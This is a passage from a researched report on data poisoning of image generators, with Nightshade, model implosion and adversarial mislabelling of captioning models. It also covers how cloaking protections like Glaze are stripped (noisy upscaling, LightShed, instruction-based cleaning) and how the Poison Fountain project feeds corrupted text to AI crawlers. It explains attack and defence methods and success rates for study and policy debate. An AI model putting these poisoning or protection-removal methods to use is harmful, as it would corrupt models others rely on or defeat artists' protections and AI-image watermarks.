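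To find out why, Wu and colleagues had the original model draw 100 pictures of each thing and compared their features. Even its trucks and cats were 60% similar by this measure. The more similar a thing was to the cats, the more the poison affected it. When the researchers added one ordinary, correctly captioned photograph of a dog, the model drew dogs again, and its trucks and airplanes recovered too.

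That last result probably explains why Nightshade did not affect unrelated words. The meme model was trained only on poisoned images, 40 times over, while the Nightshade models were also trained on tens of thousands of ordinary pictures. Wu and colleagues were studying an attacker who controls all of the fine-tuning, for example to upload a tampered model to a sharing site. That attacker doesn't want the effect to spread to unrelated words, because the spread reveals the tampering. An artist who posts images and hopes that a company will collect them doesn't control the training and has little reason to mind the spread.

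### When the whole model fails

Poison images for one word don't interfere much with those for another. Shan and colleagues poisoned one model to link "dog" with cats and "fantasy art" with Impressionism, and a prompt with both terms produced a cat in a roughly Impressionist style. When they poisoned hundreds of words at once in Stable Diffusion XL, with 100 images for each, the model began to fail at everything.

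| Poisoned words | Match between prompt and picture (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 15.0 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 28.5 |
| 250 | 0.24 | 39.6 |
| 500 | 0.21 | 47.4 |
| Random noise, for comparison | 0.20 | 49.4 |

Even "seashell", which the researchers had not poisoned and which has few close neighbours among words, came out as something like noise.

The same group later named this model implosion and tried to explain it in *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2024). They mapped cross-attention, the part of a generator that links each word in the prompt to regions of the picture. After they poisoned "bird" towards "chandelier", the map for "bird" showed the outline of a chandelier, so the model had learned a wrong but clear association. Poisoning "fish" did not affect "bird". When they poisoned 500 words,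 the maps turned into scattered noise, even for words they had not poisoned.

Ding and colleagues proposed a measure of how hard it is to learn from a set of captioned pictures, which they called alignment difficulty. For a picture x with caption y, in a set of N pairs, it is

AD(x, y) = α · D(x, y) + (1 − α) · (1/N) · Σ |D_img(x, x_k) − D_txt(y, y_k)|

D(x, y) is the distance between the picture and its own caption. The sum runs over all the pairs in the set and compares the picture's distance from each picture, D_img, with its caption's distance from that picture's caption, D_txt. It grows when similar pictures have unrelated captions. All distances lie between 0 and 1, and the researchers set α at 0.8. If a picture is 0.5 from its caption and the average mismatch in the sum is 0.15, its difficulty is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.15, or 0.43. The average difficulty of their clean data was 0.441.

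They proved that, under simplified conditions, this average can rise with each additional poisoned word. They conjecture that beyond some level of difficulty, the associations become too tangled for the model to learn, and it falls back on averages of unrelated pictures, which look like nothing in particular. They can't predict where that level is.

The main test used Stable Diffusion 1.5, fine-tuned on 50,000 pictures that included 40 Nightshade images for each poisoned word. An output counted as correct if it matched its prompt closely enough to meet a threshold that 90% of a clean model's pictures reach. The share of correct pictures fell from 90% to 73% with 100 poisoned words, 62% with 250 and 57% with 500. With 500 poisoned words, pictures for unpoisoned words were correct slightly less often than pictures for poisoned ones, at 55% against 58%.

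Damage rose with difficulty for both Nightshade images and plain wrong captions, but difficulty is a less reliable guide to damage when comparing the two kinds of poison. Poisoning 100 words with wrong captions gave a difficulty of 0.470 and left 65% of the pictures correct. Poisoning 500 words with Nightshade images gave a slightly lower difficulty, 0.465, but left only 57% correct. This may be because the researchers computed the distances with CLIP, which Nightshade's perturbations hardly affect.

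At forty images per word, poisoning 500 words takes 20,000 images, or 40% of the training set. The test with 100 words used 8%, which in a collection of 600 million would be 48 million images. Concept sparsity helps someone who wants to spoil one word, but general collapse seems to need roughly the large shares that researchers had always thought poisoning required.

A developer can also undo the implosion. Fine-tuning the imploded model on another 10,000 clean pictures raised the share of its output that was correct from 57% to 70%, but 30,000 raised it only to 73%. Ding and colleagues therefore recommend going back to a copy saved before the poisoning. The developer then loses any training done since that copy, which may be expensive. But a company would surely notice before release that a model draws noise, whereas it could more easily overlook that a model has trouble with a single word.

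### Poison through the caption

Developers have changed how they caption training pictures, and this affects which poisons work. Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, checked the documentation of 13 well-known generators and found usable information for ten. Among those ten, the developers of every generator from OpenAI's DALL·E 3 (2023) onward used captions written by a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. All of these developers except OpenAI and Google used a captioning model that anyone can download.

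Wrong captions typed by a person no longer work against a developer who replaces them using a captioning model. Nightshade images should still work, because they need captions that correctly describe the picture, and the captioning model describes it much as a person would. When Shan and colleagues had a captioning model rewrite the captions of a whole poisoned training set, the attack's success rate fell by less than 6%.

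Wu and colleagues tried a third approach, adversarial mislabelling, which reverses Nightshade's. They perturb a picture of a statue so that the captioning model describes a cat. The picture enters the training set with that caption, and the generator learns to draw statues when people ask for cats. The search works like Nightshade's, but it uses the captioning model's encoder and moves the statue's features towards those of an ordinary picture of a cat. The limit on the perturbation is 16/255, twice that in many tests of cloaks.

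This method's advantage is that the poisoner needs no knowledge of the generator. One altered picture can affect every generator whose developer uses that captioning model. Wu and colleagues think Nightshade images made for one generator will probably have little effect on others, although the transfer rates from 2023 were 72% to 90%.

They tested three popular captioning models, LLaVA, BLIP-3 and CogVLM, with 25 pairs of concepts. A perturbed picture of a statue counted as a success only if the caption mentioned a cat, didn't mention a statue and described the cat picture better than the statue picture. On pictures from LAION-Aesthetic, which often have plain backgrounds, 71% to 73% succeeded. On a collection of detailed photographs, 89% to 93% did, perhaps because detailed pictures have more room to hide a perturbation.

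The researchers then fine-tuned generators on the results. With 125 mislabelled pictures for each of 25 concepts, poisoned prompts produced the wrong thing 95% of the time on Stable Diffusion 2.1, 94% on Stable Diffusion XL and 99% on FLUX, a newer generator with a different design. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the rate was still 58% with 25 pictures per concept and 82% with 50, compared with 9% for a clean model.

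These are large doses relative to the training data. The fine-tuning set had 12,500 pictures, so 125 poisoned pictures for each of 25 concepts made up a quarter of it. All of the poisoned pictures had also already misled the captioning model. A model that the researchers trained from scratch is better evidence, because only 2.5% of its roughly 500,000 pictures were poisoned. The rate for that model was 97%.

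A developer has some simple defences. Compressing each picture as a JPEG before captioning it removed the effect completely, and a filter that compared pictures with their captions caught every poisoned pair while discarding 5% of the good ones. But when the researchers designed the perturbation to get past these two defences, the captioning model mislabelled 89% of the compressed pictures, and the filter caught only 6% of the poisoned pairs. In that test, the poisoner knew exactly which defences the developer used.

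Two stronger defences have drawbacks. DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model to clean each picture, reduced mislabelling to 1.7% even against the adapted perturbations. But it blurred the content so much that the captions got worse, and a developer with the usual quality standards would have to throw away over a quarter of the data. Cleaning 50,000 pictures also took more than 26 days on one older graphics card. The other defence has three captioning models describe each picture and chooses one description at random. This reduced mislabelling to 38%, but the poisoned prompts still failed 60% of the time.

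At first, perturbations computed for one captioning model misled other models less than 1% of the time. Wu and colleagues raised this rate by computing them against eight encoders at once. They then tested the perturbed pictures on commercial captioning services from Microsoft and Google, using four pairs of concepts that had been especially easy to mislabel in earlier tests. Microsoft's service miscaptioned 42% of the pictures and Google's miscaptioned 45%.

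The paper's summary reports a success rate of over 73% against these services, but the test used only pictures that had already misled a service. After the researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on those pictures, the poisoned prompts failed 82% of the time with Microsoft's captions and 73% with Google's. A poisoner can select pictures the same way cheaply, since the services charged $0.60 and $1.50 per thousand captions. Without checking the captions first, a poisoner would need about 300 altered pictures to get 125 wrong captions from Microsoft. The researchers reported the weakness to both companies, and Microsoft replied that it had no security impact.

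### From the laboratory to released models

In all these experiments, the researchers poisoned models they were training or fine-tuning themselves. They knew how many poison images they had used, and most of the training sets were small. None of the papers reports that artists' images damaged a released generator. When the Chicago group announced Nightshade in 2023, Vitaly Shmatikov, a Cornell University professor who studies the security of AI models, said that researchers hadn't yet seen poisoning attacks on modern models in the wild. According to Capacity Media's *University of Chicago researchers unleash AI poison*, he added that it could be "just a matter of time".

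Slight damage would be hard to recognize from outside, because generators trained on clean data also sometimes draw the wrong thing. A company that found poison in its data would also have little reason to announce it, so the lack of a known case is only weak evidence that nothing has happened. But a released model that reliably drew cows when asked for cars would be hard to miss, and the experiments don't show that protest could produce one. Whether it could depends partly on how many poison images are online and how well their makers coordinate, and neither is known.

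In the experiments, every poison image for a word pushed the model toward the same wrong concept. If a hundred artists each chose their own word, or their own wrong concept for the same word, their images would lose much of that consistency. TechSpot's *Nightshade, a free tool to poison AI data scraping* describes the program as working best when a group of artists use it together against a particular model.

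Shan and colleagues suggest that large companies could poison their images too. Disney, for example, could poison its pictures of Cinderella and agree with other companies on how to poison pictures of mermaids. Poisoning probably has the best chance against a large model when it targets the names of characters, because these names are rare in captions and a single company may publish many of the pictures from which a model learns them.

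## How protections are removed and how well they hold

If a better version of Glaze comes out after an artist posts a cloaked picture, the artist can cloak the picture again and replace it on their own page, but they can't change any copies that other people or web archives have saved. An imitator with an old copy can wait for a better way to remove its cloak. To protect the picture for good, the cloak would have to withstand removal methods invented after the artist posted it.

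### The argument about faces

*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) made this case against Fawkes and LowKey, a similar tool. In the usual test of such tools, a user alters some photographs, a company trains a model on them, and researchers check whether the model recognizes the user. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues thought this left out what happens next, so they described a game with many rounds. In each round, users post new photographs, perhaps with a better cloak, and the company may adopt a better model. The company also keeps the photographs from earlier rounds. Once it finds a method that defeats the old cloaks, it can train on those photographs alone.

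A company that doesn't want to wait can use the cloaking tool to train its system to recognize cloaked faces. Fawkes and LowKey were free, so anyone could use them to make matched pairs of clean and cloaked photographs from a public collection of faces. The researchers did this and trained an encoder to give both photographs in a pair similar features. Before this training, the recognition system misidentified cloaked users 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for other people. Afterwards, it made no more mistakes about cloaked users than about anyone else. The researchers also trained a model to detect cloaks. It found 99.8% of the cloaked photographs, and 99.8% of the photographs it flagged were cloaked.

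A company willing to wait for newer encoders doesn't need to know about the tool. Version 1.0 of Fawkes, released in April 2021, always defeated the encoder it was designed against but failed against MagFace, which had come out a month earlier. LowKey defeated MagFace but not a version of CLIP that the researchers had fine-tuned on faces. Switching to a newer cloak didn't help users much either. When half of a user's photographs had the original Fawkes cloak and half had the new one, the encoder that version 1.0 had always defeated made mistakes only 6% of the time.

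These experiments used tidy collections of celebrity photographs, with one cloaked user at a time, which probably made the company's job easier than it would be in practice. The argument about timing doesn't depend on those conditions. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues concluded that there could be no real arms race over face cloaks, because a better cloak can't protect a photograph that someone has already collected, and they hoped for legislation instead.

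### How far this applies to art

Much of the argument also applies to Glaze, because it is free, an imitator can run it on any picture, and many artists have years of uncloaked work online. But faces and styles differ in ways that affect how far the argument applies.

Faces change slowly enough that a system trained on photographs of someone at 20 can recognize them at 30, so a company can ignore newer photographs. An artist's style may change faster, and clients mostly pay for new work. Someone who removes a cloak from a 2023 picture years later gets the artist's 2023 style. That delay helps an illustrator whose style has since changed, but does very little for one whose clients want a look that hasn't changed in 20 years. Waiting for a way to remove cloaks is also less attractive to someone who wants to sell imitations this month than to a company collecting pictures for future models.

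A single uncloaked photograph greatly weakened the protection in the face experiments, because the system compared each new face with the most similar photograph it had. A fine-tuned generator instead blends what it learns from all its training pictures, which is probably why Glaze still did well in 2023 when the artist had cloaked only a quarter of them. But that test assumed the imitator trained on every picture. An imitator who could detect cloaking could discard the cloaked quarter and train on the rest.

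The person who alters the picture can also have the advantage of moving second. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that this happens when the picture has to get past a model already in use. The model's operator has already chosen a defence, and the person can keep adjusting the picture until it gets through. A perturbation may therefore be quite good at misleading a filter today even if it can't reliably protect art for ten years.

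### Why adding noise removes a cloak

People found simple ways around the early protections almost at once. In April 2023, *JPEG Compressed Images Can Bypass Protections Against AI Editing* reported that saving a protected picture as a JPEG could make it editable again. JPEG compression shrinks files by discarding fine detail that people barely notice, and much of a typical perturbation is fine detail.

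Most later methods add noise and then have a diffusion model remove it. Researchers call this kind of cleaning purification. In DiffPure, the best-known version, the noisy picture is

x_t = √a · (x + δ) + √(1 − a) · ε

where x + δ is the cloaked picture, ε is random noise, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that falls as the imitator adds more noise. Suppose a is 0.9 and pixel values run from −1 to 1. A perturbation of 8/255 then changes each value by at most about 0.06, while the typical size of the added noise is 0.32, about five times as much.

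The diffusion model then estimates what the picture looked like without the noise. It was trained on ordinary pictures, which don't contain anything like δ, and it can hardly distinguish a faint irregular pattern from the noise on top of it, so it removes both. Outlines and large areas of colour survive because they are much stronger than the noise. The Glaze Project compares the process to firing many small pellets at a picture and letting a model fill in the holes.

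Brushwork and paper grain are fine detail, like the cloak, so an imitator who removes the cloak can lose them too. Too little noise leaves the cloak in place, while too much makes the model add texture that the artist never painted.

### The 2024 test

In late 2023, IMPRESS became the first method designed specifically to remove cloaks from art. The Glaze team objected that its developers had relied on automated scores instead of asking people, and that it did little against cloaks on the work of contemporary artists whose art the generator hadn't already learned.

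The paper that changed the debate, *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, came out the following June. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) studied what a forger with little skill could do by combining existing software. Their best method was a small change to one the Glaze team had tried in 2023, compressing a picture and then enlarging it with an upscaler, a model that adds detail to small images. Hönig and colleagues found that the upscaler magnified the marks left by compression. But it was good at removing random noise, because its developers had trained it on noisy pictures. The researchers therefore replaced the compression with noise and called the method noisy upscaling.

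They tested noisy upscaling on the work of five historical and five contemporary artists. They cloaked the work with Glaze 1.1.1, Mist or Anti-DreamBooth, using the settings that protected most. Then they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 pictures per artist and used it to generate images of ten subjects, such as a shoe and an astronaut riding a horse. They also tried plain noise, DiffPure, an improved version of IMPRESS, and no countermeasure.

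Paid raters recruited online compared pairs of imitations, one from a model trained on cloaked art and the other from a model trained on the same artist's uncloaked originals. Five raters judged each pair for quality and for style in separate studies, and the researchers averaged the results. The success rate is how often raters preferred the imitation made from cloaked art. It would be 50% if the cloak no longer made any difference, since raters would have no reason to prefer either picture, and close to zero if the cloak still worked perfectly.

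With noisy upscaling, the median artist had a rate of 40% or slightly more for each of the three tools. The rate was 42.2% for historical artists and 43.5% for contemporary ones, so noisy upscaling didn't share the weakness that the Glaze team found in IMPRESS. An imitator can also try all four methods and keep the best picture. For most artists, this gave results as good as imitations from uncloaked art, although the comparison is slightly unfair because it sets the best of four attempts against a single one.

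The rate measures only how much the cloak worsens an imitation, so a rate of 40% doesn't mean that 40% of the imitations were good. Hönig and colleagues looked at pairs in which all five raters had preferred the imitation made from uncloaked art, and in many of them neither picture had captured the style. The rate also varied a great deal between artists, and those who seemed best protected tended to be the ones whose styles the generator copied badly even from uncloaked art.

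### Thirty per cent or ten

Raters preferred the imitation from Glazed art 30% of the time even when nobody had tried to remove the cloak, which is perhaps more worrying for artists than the results with countermeasures. Hönig and colleagues contrast the 30% with a rate of "at most 10%" in the original evaluation of Glaze.

The Glaze team never measured how often raters prefer an imitation made from cloaked art to one made from uncloaked art. Hönig and colleagues derived a maximum of 10% from the 2023 results, in which imitation failed in about 4% of cases with uncloaked art and succeeded in about 6% with cloaked art. A rater should prefer the imitation from cloaked art only if it succeeded or the other failed, so the rate can be no higher than the sum of the two figures.

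The comparison is rough because the 2023 judges were mostly artists rating the protection, while the 2024 judges were members of the public choosing between two pictures. Hönig and colleagues wanted to use artists, but most they approached didn't want to help with a study of the tools' failings. They argue that the public's opinion matters too, because the public buys art.

They attribute the gap mainly to the fine-tuning script. They used a standard one from Hugging Face, a site where people share models and code, and it differed from the Glaze team's script in its software library, model and settings. When they ran both scripts on one artist's Glazed pictures, the cloak worked well against the Glaze team's script and much less well against the Hugging Face one. This is good evidence for their explanation, though a test on one artist can't show how much of the gap the script accounts for.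 Whatever the exact figure, the result is bad for artists because they can't control which script an imitator uses.

### Learning what a tool adds

Noisy upscaling treats every cloak alike. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) instead used the approach that had worked against Fawkes. They ran the public tools on many pictures, trained a model on the results to learn what each tool adds, then used it to find and subtract the perturbation in new pictures.

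LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade images and didn't flag any clean ones. One trained model could also recognize several tools' perturbations. LightShed may work partly because the tools are repetitive. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, Glaze leaves regular patterns that recur from picture to picture, which a purification model can learn.

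Shawn Shan had been content for developers to detect Nightshade images and discard them, but a developer with a tool like LightShed can clean the images and train on them anyway. Even if the next version of Nightshade gets past a detector trained on the current one, the developer could download it on the day of its release and retrain the detector on it.

### A one-line instruction

By early 2026, imitators no longer needed a special method to remove protections. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave protected pictures to ordinary image-editing models with instructions such as "Denoise the image". They used four models that anyone can download, including FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, as well as GPT-4o's image generator.

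This works for much the same reason as DiffPure. The model compresses the picture into features, which removes some of the perturbation, and then redraws it using what it learned from clean pictures. The user can set how much of the original to replace. Larger and newer models were better at removing the perturbation.

The researchers tried this in eight case studies covering six kinds of protection. In the four where specialized removal methods already existed, including noisy upscaling and LightShed, they report that the general models did better than those methods. People who looked at pictures cleaned of Mist found that the quality was high and the style was intact. For some case studies, the researchers tried eight pairs of instructions and reported the best result, so a person who tries only one pair may get slightly worse results.

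They also tried to design perturbations that would survive cleaning. For two of the protection schemes, they included the cleaning model in the search for the perturbation, but the model removed the new perturbations as easily as the old ones. They think altering broad, gradual features of a picture may be more promising than altering fine detail. A watermark called VINE does this and resisted the cleaning better, but cropping 0.7% off the picture destroyed it.

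In several of the case studies, the same instruction also removed watermarks that identify AI-generated images and perturbations meant to stop people from making fake pictures of someone's face. Any model that redraws pictures well enough to defeat Glaze-like tools is likely to threaten these safeguards too, whether or not there is a dispute with artists.

In June 2026, Xu, Fang and colleagues returned to specialized methods in *Bypassing Copyright Protection in Diffusion-based Customization via Two-Stage Latent Feature Optimization*. They noticed that an imitator can measure the damage a cloak does to a picture's encoded features. When a generator encodes and then decodes an ordinary picture, it gets back nearly the same picture, but with a cloaked picture it doesn't, because the features no longer properly describe even the cloaked version.

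Their method therefore repairs the features rather than the pixels. The first stage adjusts the features until they decode to something close to the cloaked picture and are also plausible under the diffusion model. This suppresses the fine-grained noise. The second stage compares pixels to recover the larger shapes and colours. Xu and colleagues report that the method beat DiffPure and IMPRESS. The imitator needs full access to the generator, which downloading Stable Diffusion provides, but does not need the original picture or any knowledge of the cloak.

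### Protection that helps an editor

Some people protect a picture to stop others from editing it with AI, which doesn't require fine-tuning a model. Tang, Ayambem and colleagues (2025) found in *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* that protection could make the edits follow instructions more closely.

They took about 8,000 captioned photographs and had a language model write two new captions for each. One described a similar scene, such as a boy going into a brick house when the original caption described a girl going into a wooden cabin. The other described a very different scene, such as two cats on a couch. They then used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to edit both the original photograph and a copy protected with PhotoGuard to match each new caption. They also used it to change the style of photographs and artworks. The table shows how often, by two automated scores,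 the edited protected copy matched the prompt at least as well as the edited original.

| Protection and task | CLIP-S | PAC-S++ |
|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, photograph changed to a similar scene | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| PhotoGuard, photograph changed to a different scene | 61.5% | 67.8% |
| PhotoGuard, photograph changed to a famous art style | 77.5% | 68.4% |
| Mist, artwork changed to an unrelated style | 54.2% | 56.9% |
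| Glaze, artwork changed to an unrelated style | 54.1% | 56.9% |

To edit a picture, the generator adds noise and then removes it, guided by the prompt. Tang and colleagues suggest that the generator tends to replace the noisier parts of the picture and keep the cleaner ones. A perturbation makes more of the picture look noisy, so the generator replaces more of it with content that matches the prompt.

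The result for PhotoGuard is fairly strong, especially for changes of style. The result for Glaze and Mist is weak, since 54% is close to an even split and includes ties. Both scores also measure only how well the picture fits the prompt, so an edit that has lost much of the original could score well. Glaze was not built to stop people from turning a Baroque painting into a Cubist one, and the study gives no reason to think that Glazing a portfolio helps someone fine-tune a generator on it.

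### What the defenders answer

Hönig and colleagues sent their findings to the developers of all three tools before publishing. The Glaze team reproduced the attack, agreed that it significantly weakened version 1's protection, and found that it also had some effect on version 2.0. The team then released version 2.1, with what it called short-term tweaks against noisy upscaling, and said it was planning a stronger update.

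The team's main criticism was that the attack ruins some of the art. Faces, textured work and high-contrast pictures came out badly in the team's tests. Smooth pictures with flat colours lost their protection more easily, especially in styles that generators already know well, such as anime. But the team had at first used its own version of the attack, and later acknowledged that the attackers' code produced better pictures.

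This is bad for digital illustrators, because flat modern work seems to be the easiest to clean, and Kang and colleagues found that it was often hard to protect in the first place. They also report that when an imitator uses strong purification, no choice of cloak and strength protects many of the artworks.

Hönig and colleagues tested Glaze only up to version 2.0, so their figures don't measure how well version 2.1 works. The Glaze team's own evidence for 2.1 is three kinds of sample images. The Glaze Project's home page, *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*, announces no stronger protection since 2.1.

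Other researchers are trying to make cloaks that survive cleaning. *BlurGuard* (2025) judges each protection by its worst result after seven different purification methods, which is the right standard because an imitator can try several and keep the one that works. BlurGuard did better than most earlier protections by this measure and was also less visible. But the test covers only methods known in 2025, and an imitator may also use a different generator from the one the artist's software assumed. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) studies that case, in which the protection is computed against one model and the attacker cleans and edits the picture with others.

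A more modest defence of the tools is that they only have to make imitation more trouble than it is worth. This is a reasonable way to think about security, since a bicycle lock is useful even though an angle grinder can cut it. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Artists are taking things into their own hands to protect their work* said that the tools make imitation harder without ending it, and one of them expected the tools to become weaker as AI gets stronger.

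Cloaking adds little work for an imitator. An artist may spend hours cloaking a whole portfolio, but the imitator has to clean only about 20 pictures from it, and is already using a graphics card and some technical knowledge to fine-tune the generator. In 2023 the imitator also had to discover that the pictures were cloaked and learn how to remove the cloaking. That was probably more work than the cleaning itself, but it has become much easier now that a general image model can clean pictures on request.

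### Whether to publish an attack

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who worked on both the face study and the 2024 art study, explained why he breaks other people's defences in the essay "Why I Attack". Hönig, Carlini and their colleagues also defend the practice in their paper, saying they wanted to help artists decide how to protect themselves and didn't try to build the best possible imitation method. An artist who trusts a weak tool may post work they would otherwise have kept offline, and end up worse off than with no tool. Cloaking also leaves marks on the art.

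They add that noisy upscaling uses only techniques that existed before the tools came out, so forgers could have been using it from the start. This is a good but incomplete argument against secrecy. The Glaze team had tried a very similar combination of techniques and thought it didn't work, so publishing the version that does work must have saved some forgers the trouble of finding it.

The Glaze team didn't object to publication, and it thanked the researchers for testing the tool rigorously and warning the team in advance. But it rejected what it took to be the paper's position, that nobody should release a protective tool that someone might break later. It pointed to virus scanners, firewalls and spam filters, which are useful even though they are imperfect. It argued that artists are suffering harm now, and that most of them understand they will have to update their software and Glaze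 their pictures again.

The comparison with virus scanners works only for pictures that an artist hasn't posted yet. Updating a scanner protects the same computer from new viruses, but updating a cloak doesn't protect copies that an imitator has already saved. Those copies may be more like an intercepted encrypted letter, which someone can keep until the code is broken.

Both sides also rely on claims about how artists behave, but neither offers figures. Hönig and colleagues are right to worry about false security if many artists post more because they trust Glaze. But if most would have posted anyway, as people who need clients often must, they lose only some time and a little image quality by using a partial defence.

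The code for the 2026 attacks by Pleimling and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues is public. According to LightShed's website, Foerster's team shares LightShed's code only on request and for research. Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi, one of LightShed's developers, described the work as a chance to "co-evolve defenses", and TU Darmstadt's *Light in the darkness* calls it a wake-up call. Restricting the code probably delays unskilled imitators somewhat, but it can't do much to stop a company whose own researchers can read the paper. The restriction also matters less and less if general models remove the same perturbations.

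### Who still has trouble with a cloaked picture

The tools work best against someone who saves a few pictures, runs a standard fine-tuning script and gives up if the results look wrong. Even the old version of Glaze lowered such a person's success rate from 50% to 30%, and version 2.1 may do better. The artist also benefits if the imitator never realizes why the pictures came out badly, or moves on to an artist who is easier to copy.

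But that kind of imitator may now be using a different method. When Glaze 2 came out, Zhao told VentureBeat that there was no easy way to mimic an artist with closed generators such as DALL-E 3 or Gemini. In March 2025, ChatGPT began producing pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio, for anyone who asked. OpenAI then added safeguards to block some requests for the styles of living artists. These safeguards now help protect artists from casual users of such services, whether or not the artists have cloaked their work.

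A cloak offers little protection against someone who is determined to copy a particular artist and willing to try several methods. It may still spoil the finer texture in imitations of heavily worked paintings. For flat digital art, the 2024 results and all those since suggest that it will do little more than add a step to the imitator's work.

Protections are even less of a technical obstacle for a large developer. Cleaning 100 million pictures would take about five days on 10,000 older graphics cards at the speed Wu and colleagues reported for DiffPure. A developer with a good detector would have to clean only the pictures the detector flagged.

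Developers may not bother to remove these protections, even when they can. If altered pictures make up a tiny part of a collection and do no visible harm, developers have little reason to look for them, and the perturbations will stay in. Companies that only sort, caption or moderate pictures also have little reason to look. Even a cloak that a determined imitator can remove in a minute will therefore still be there when the picture reaches a system whose operator never thought to check for it.

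## How much protest material reaches training data

An altered picture can affect an image generator only if someone collects it, keeps it and trains on it. Large developers rarely publish what they collect or discard, so an outsider can't trace a drawing from an artist's page into a commercial model. Text is easier to trace because some archives and filters are public, and in 2026 researchers followed the output of three protest tools part of the way to training data.

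### From a web page to a training set

Crawlers usually collect the images used for training, so some protest material never reaches training data because website owners block them. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that over 28% of the most actively maintained sources in C4, a widely used text collection, became fully restricted between 2023 and 2024. Blocking crawlers gives an artist who cloaks pictures a second layer of protection, but it works against poisoning a model, because a picture behind a working block never reaches the training set.

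Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the web and gives the archive away, mostly stores the code of web pages, which contains the address of each picture and often a short description, but not the picture itself. The compilers of LAION took addresses and descriptions from this archive, so anyone who wants to train on the collection has to download the pictures separately. By then some have disappeared and others have changed. According to work by Nicholas Carlini and others that Zhang and colleagues cite, someone could have gained control of 0.01% of a 400-million-picture version of LAION for about $60 by buying expired web domains that the collection still listed. Artists can exploit the same weakness on their own websites by replacing an old picture with a cloaked one at the same address. Anyone who downloads the collection later then gets the cloaked picture.

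The developer's software then extracts the main text from each page, leaving out menus and code. It also shrinks or crops pictures to the size the model needs, and may compress them again. These changes to the pictures can weaken a perturbation, by an amount that depends on the tool and the settings.

Filters remove much of the rest. Image filters commonly drop files that are too small, adult content and pictures that don't match their captions. A Nightshade picture probably passes these checks, but a developer who also ran a detector such as LightShed would remove it.

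Some website owners want their pages to fail these filters. *Fuzzy Canary* (ice-ice-bear, 2026) describes a free program that hides links to pornographic sites in a page's code. Visitors don't see the links, but a developer's safety filter may flag them and exclude the whole page from the training data.

Developers also remove duplicates. Many artists posted a clean version of a picture years before they posted a cloaked one, and a program that looks for near-duplicates will probably treat the two as the same picture. Which copy it keeps may depend on something arbitrary, such as the order of the files.

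Many developers then have a vision-language model rewrite the captions, which gets rid of typed errors but not of Nightshade's perturbations.

Companies get some training data without using crawlers. A company that licenses pictures from a stock agency gets altered ones only if contributors upload them to the agency. A social media company that trains on its users' posts already has the pictures on its servers, so blocking crawlers doesn't affect its access to them. Cloaked pictures are probably more common in social media data than in stock agency data, because illustrators post so much of their work on social media.

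### What 931,640 Reddit posts contain

*Anti-AI in the Wild*, by Zhang and colleagues, is the most thorough study so far of what protesters discuss and where some of their material ends up. The researchers collected 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities, from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to June 2026. Four were large general communities about AI. The other 21 focused on the dispute over AI: 15 were against it, four were in favour and two were mixed.

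The researchers searched the posts for 46 known tools and actions and found 23,913 candidates. A language model then selected 3,312 posts as describing a concrete action against AI, and its choices agreed well with those of human readers. The researchers call these posts "actions", though some only ask how to use a tool or discuss it at length.

About half of these actions, 1,678, came from the communities devoted to the dispute. Of those, 936 were directed at crawling or training data, including 564 that concerned image cloaking. In the general communities, most actions were about detecting AI-written text, often in schoolwork.

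Of the 3,312 actions, 151 (4.6%) involved data poisoning. But the researchers counted most posts about Nightshade as image cloaking, because it alters pictures. Nightshade was the most frequently mentioned tool of that kind, with 465 mentions to 446 for Glaze, so the 4.6% mostly covers the poisoning of text and code. A single community devoted to one tool for poisoning text or code accounted for 59 of the 151 actions.

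People discussed these tools much more often than they reported using them. In the communities opposed to AI, 58.8% of the posts about cloaking, poisoning and tarpits only discussed the tools, while 30.7% recommended using one and 7.5% explained how. Of the 252 full threads (posts and comments) that mentioned Nightshade, 77% contained doubts about the tools and about 10% contained a claim that someone had used one.

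The study also found that 30.0% of posts in the communities devoted to the dispute were toxic, meaning rude or insulting enough to drive people away, compared with 4.4% in the general communities. People who posted about actions against AI were less likely to post anything toxic than other members of the same community who posted about as often, so they did not account for the difference.

### Poison Fountain

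Poison Fountain, the tool with its own Reddit community, is a web service that produces text and code containing deliberate errors, with a new version for every request. Participating website owners serve this material to suspected AI crawlers in place of real pages, or hide links to it where only a crawler is likely to follow them.

Poison Fountain's motive differs from that of most artists. On its website, the project agrees with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that machine intelligence threatens the human species, and adds, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports that an unnamed insider told The Register that the project's members work for major American AI companies. The insider also said that regulation could no longer stop a technology that had spread worldwide,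 and called the service a weapon.

The project is ambitious but seems to depend on very few people. One developer runs the service and announced 11 new versions of it between February and June 2026. According to Zhang and colleagues, this developer also wrote more than half of the posts in the project's Reddit community and almost a quarter of the comments.

Other people have made the service easier to use. One volunteer wrote *Discourse Poison Fountain*, an add-on for internet forums that puts hidden links to the poisoned material on every page. By default, it also lists the material in robots.txt as something crawlers should skip, so only crawlers whose operators ignore such requests should collect it. This is a fair way to choose targets, but it also keeps the poison out of any archive whose crawler follows the rules.

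### Crawler tarpits

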